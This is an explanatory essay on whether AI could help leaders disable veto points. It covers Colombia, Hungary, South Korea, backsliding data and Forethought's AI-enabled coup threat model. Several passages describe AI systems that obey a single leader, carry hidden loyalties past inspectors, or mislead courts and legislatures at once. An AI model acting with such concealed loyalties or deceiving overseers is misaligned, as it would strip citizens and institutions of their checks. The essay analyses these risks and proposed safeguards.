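When Colombia's president Álvaro Uribe tried to stay in power, he was more popular than Orbán. Congress had already changed the constitution to let him run for a second term, and the Constitutional Court had allowed it. His supporters then collected millions of signatures for a referendum on a third term, and Congress approved the referendum in 2009. Uribe would probably have won both the referendum and the election.

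In February 2010, Colombia's Constitutional Court voted seven to two to block a referendum on letting President Álvaro Uribe run for a third term. It found that the signature campaign had broken spending limits and that Congress had broken its own procedures. It also held that a third term would upset the balance of powers so badly that it would amount to replacing the constitution. Uribe accepted the ruling and left office that August.

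The political scientist Laura Gamboa has compared Colombia with Venezuela, where President Hugo Chávez took over the courts and the legislature. She gives much of the credit to Uribe's opponents, who stayed in Congress, slowed the referendum bill down and documented the violations that the court later cited. Chávez's opponents supported a coup and an oil strike, then boycotted the 2005 legislative election, which left his supporters with every seat. If she is right, whether a veto point survives depends partly on whether opponents keep using it.

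Uribe persuaded most of the country and most of Congress, but his popularity did not sway seven judges. If he had been able to appoint those judges first, as Orbán did, the same popularity would probably have been enough.

### How often such attempts succeed

The best figures come from datasets that track the quality of each country's democracy over time. In a 2021 paper, the political scientist Vanessa Boese and colleagues studied substantial, lasting declines in democracies since 1900. Only about one democracy in five avoided breakdown once such a decline had begun. Of 59 declines since 1993, 36 had ended in breakdown. Democracies whose courts could strongly restrain the government were more likely to avoid a decline and more likely to survive one.

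These odds make attempts to capture institutions look more likely to destroy democracy than they are. The study counts only declines large enough to measure, so it misses many attempts that a court or legislature stopped early. It also includes military coups. If twenty leaders try to pack a court, fifteen fail at once and four of the other five go on to destroy democracy, the recorded success rate would be 80%, but the true rate would be 20%.

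Many of the losses are also temporary. Marina Nord and colleagues used the same kind of data but included declines in countries that were already autocratic. They found that about half of all declines since 1900 later reversed, as did 73% of those in the last 30 years. A persuader who captures the institutions may therefore hold them for years and then lose them.

None of these figures measures the role of persuasion, and nearly all the cases predate capable chatbots. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) argues that AI can extend the reach of authoritarian practices, make them cheaper and hide who is responsible, but does not originate them. That would help a leader who has already captured the courts more than one who is still trying to. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that voters control a government by threatening to vote it out, but the government can also control voters,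 for example by restricting what they may say, and may have better AI to do it with.

### People who refuse

On the night of December 3, 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Within about three hours, 190 of its 300 members had reached the chamber and voted unanimously to end martial law. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April, it attributed the quick vote partly to the public's resistance and partly to soldiers and police who had been slow to carry out their orders.

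Soldiers have no legal veto, but they can block an order if they all refuse to carry it out. The research group Forethought fears that AI could remove this check. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), it argues that even dictators have to rely on other people to fight, run the government and keep the economy going, which spreads power through society. The table lists several checks that Forethought thinks could weaken.

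| Check today | Why it might weaken |
|---|---|
| Soldiers refuse unlawful orders | Machines that replaced them might obey a single leader |
| Officials resign and workers strike | AI could do their jobs |
| Employees report wrongdoing | Fewer people would be involved in the most sensitive work |
| Outside experts inspect AI systems | A leading company might have far better AI than its inspectors, so a hidden loyalty could escape them |
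| Rivals resist | A few people might keep the most capable AI to themselves |

All this is a scenario, and Forethought says it would take AI far more capable than what existed in April 2025. AI has improved a great deal since then, but the changes in the first two rows would also require governments and armies to replace people with AI, including machines that can do a soldier's physical work.

Forethought's argument depends much more on AI replacing labor than on persuasion. It includes persuasion among the abilities that a small group might monopolize, but a leader whose machines obeyed every order wouldn't have to talk any soldiers into a coup. AI could therefore make such a coup possible even if it argued no better than an average canvasser. While people still did the work, even an AI that could out-argue anyone would have to persuade a great many of them.

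Somebody would have to approve the replacement first, though. An army can't buy thousands of autonomous weapons without a budget, and a president who wants to replace officials may need new laws and will probably face lawsuits. The usual veto points could therefore stop the plan while people still held the jobs. In one of Forethought's scenarios, however, a popular president replaces officials despite resignations and protests in the media, and the courts allow it.

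But the people at those veto points would think they were deciding whether to buy a cheaper service or a better weapon, not voting on a coup. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) expects military leaders to conclude that faster and possibly cheaper AI systems should replace human operators, and notes that a country that held back might look irresponsible. It also asks whether such systems can leave any room for human disobedience. A legislator who insisted on that room would be asking for a weapon that sometimes doesn't fire when ordered to, and would have to defend what looks like a defect.

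### Power without a coup

Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, thinks the same loss of leverage could happen without anyone seizing power. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi recorded in December 2025, she pointed out that anyone who wants to run Amazon, invade a country or launch a coup needs a lot of people to cooperate, which "puts a limit on how crazy your project can be". She expects the limit to disappear once AI can do most or all human work, because most people would then have no labor to withhold.

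Elections could continue in her scenario. Parties would choose their candidates with help from large technology companies' AI systems, which would favor candidates the companies liked. Voters would live on payments from the state and vote for whoever offered the most. A small group would set foreign policy and decide what to invest in. All the veto points would still exist, but the people who held them would no longer decide much that mattered.

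Persuasion plays a larger part here than in a military coup. Hadshar imagines companies and governments using AI to turn the public against their opponents and to make deals with anyone who might get in the way. She is more concerned about specific groups than about the general public, and wonders how journalists and the Supreme Court will get their information in 10 or 20 years. If events move too fast to follow without AI, they may have to rely on it whether or not they trust it.

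She also says she wouldn't be very concerned about extreme concentration of power if AI stopped improving. The scenario therefore gives little reason to think today's persuasive chatbots could make institutions irrelevant.

### Rivals, witnesses and shared failures

One reply is that a group trying to seize power would face opponents who also have AI. Forethought agrees that a small group would still find it hard to take over a country if everyone had the same capabilities, but it worries that rising costs, faster progress or a government merger of the leading projects could leave one group far ahead. As of April 2025, three companies had at some point led a well-known test of scientific knowledge. These companies can watch one another, whereas a single national project would have no domestic rival of equal capability to watch it.

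Public awareness of an attempt to disable vetoes helps only if it comes early enough. Hungary's government did nearly everything in public, through laws that anyone could read, and its opponents noticed each step but lacked the votes to stop it. In Colombia and South Korea, people noticed while a court or a legislature still had the power to act. People might not notice a hidden loyalty inside an AI system at all.

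Hadshar considers a version of this objection the strongest one to her own view. Almost everyone, including some of today's elites, would lose if a tiny group took control, and so has a reason to prevent it. She doubts this will be enough, because people with a shared interest often fail to act together, and she sees no sign that the powerful have ever become sensible in time. But AI might also help large groups organize, and she allows that this could make the majority more powerful than it has ever been.

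*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues more generally that concentrated power does not by itself prove that a catastrophe will follow, and that anyone who predicts one has to explain why the available corrections would fail. Forethought explains why refusal might fail. It is harder to explain why courts, legislatures, rival companies, foreign governments and the rest of the army would all fail at about the same time. A coup may not need that many failures, however. Forethought notes that some coups have succeeded with just a few battalions because the other forces did not intervene.

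Suppose a takeover must get past five bodies, and each has a 20% chance of failing to stop it. If they fail independently, the chance that all five fail is about one in 3,000. Now suppose all five rely on the same AI system, and there is a 5% chance that it misleads all of them at once. The chance that all five fail is then slightly over 5%, more than 150 times higher. These numbers are invented, but they show that a fairly unlikely shared fault can matter more than the weakness of any single body.

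Some of that dependence already exists among businesses. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* cites a 2025 estimate that three companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) supplied 88% of the AI that businesses use through direct software connections, and warns that a fault at one supplier could affect many of its customers at once. It is not yet clear whether courts and legislatures will come to rely on so few suppliers, and governments can influence this through what they buy. Forethought recommends that governments get AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers and never let one person direct enough military AI to stage a coup. Hadshar would like several branches of government to have the best AI.

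These measures can strengthen one check while weakening another. Hadshar's example is inspections for hidden loyalties, which could stop a company from taking over but would also stop it from secretly adding a way to disable its systems if a government abused them. Stricter government oversight of AI companies similarly makes a coup by a company less likely but gives officials more power to misuse.
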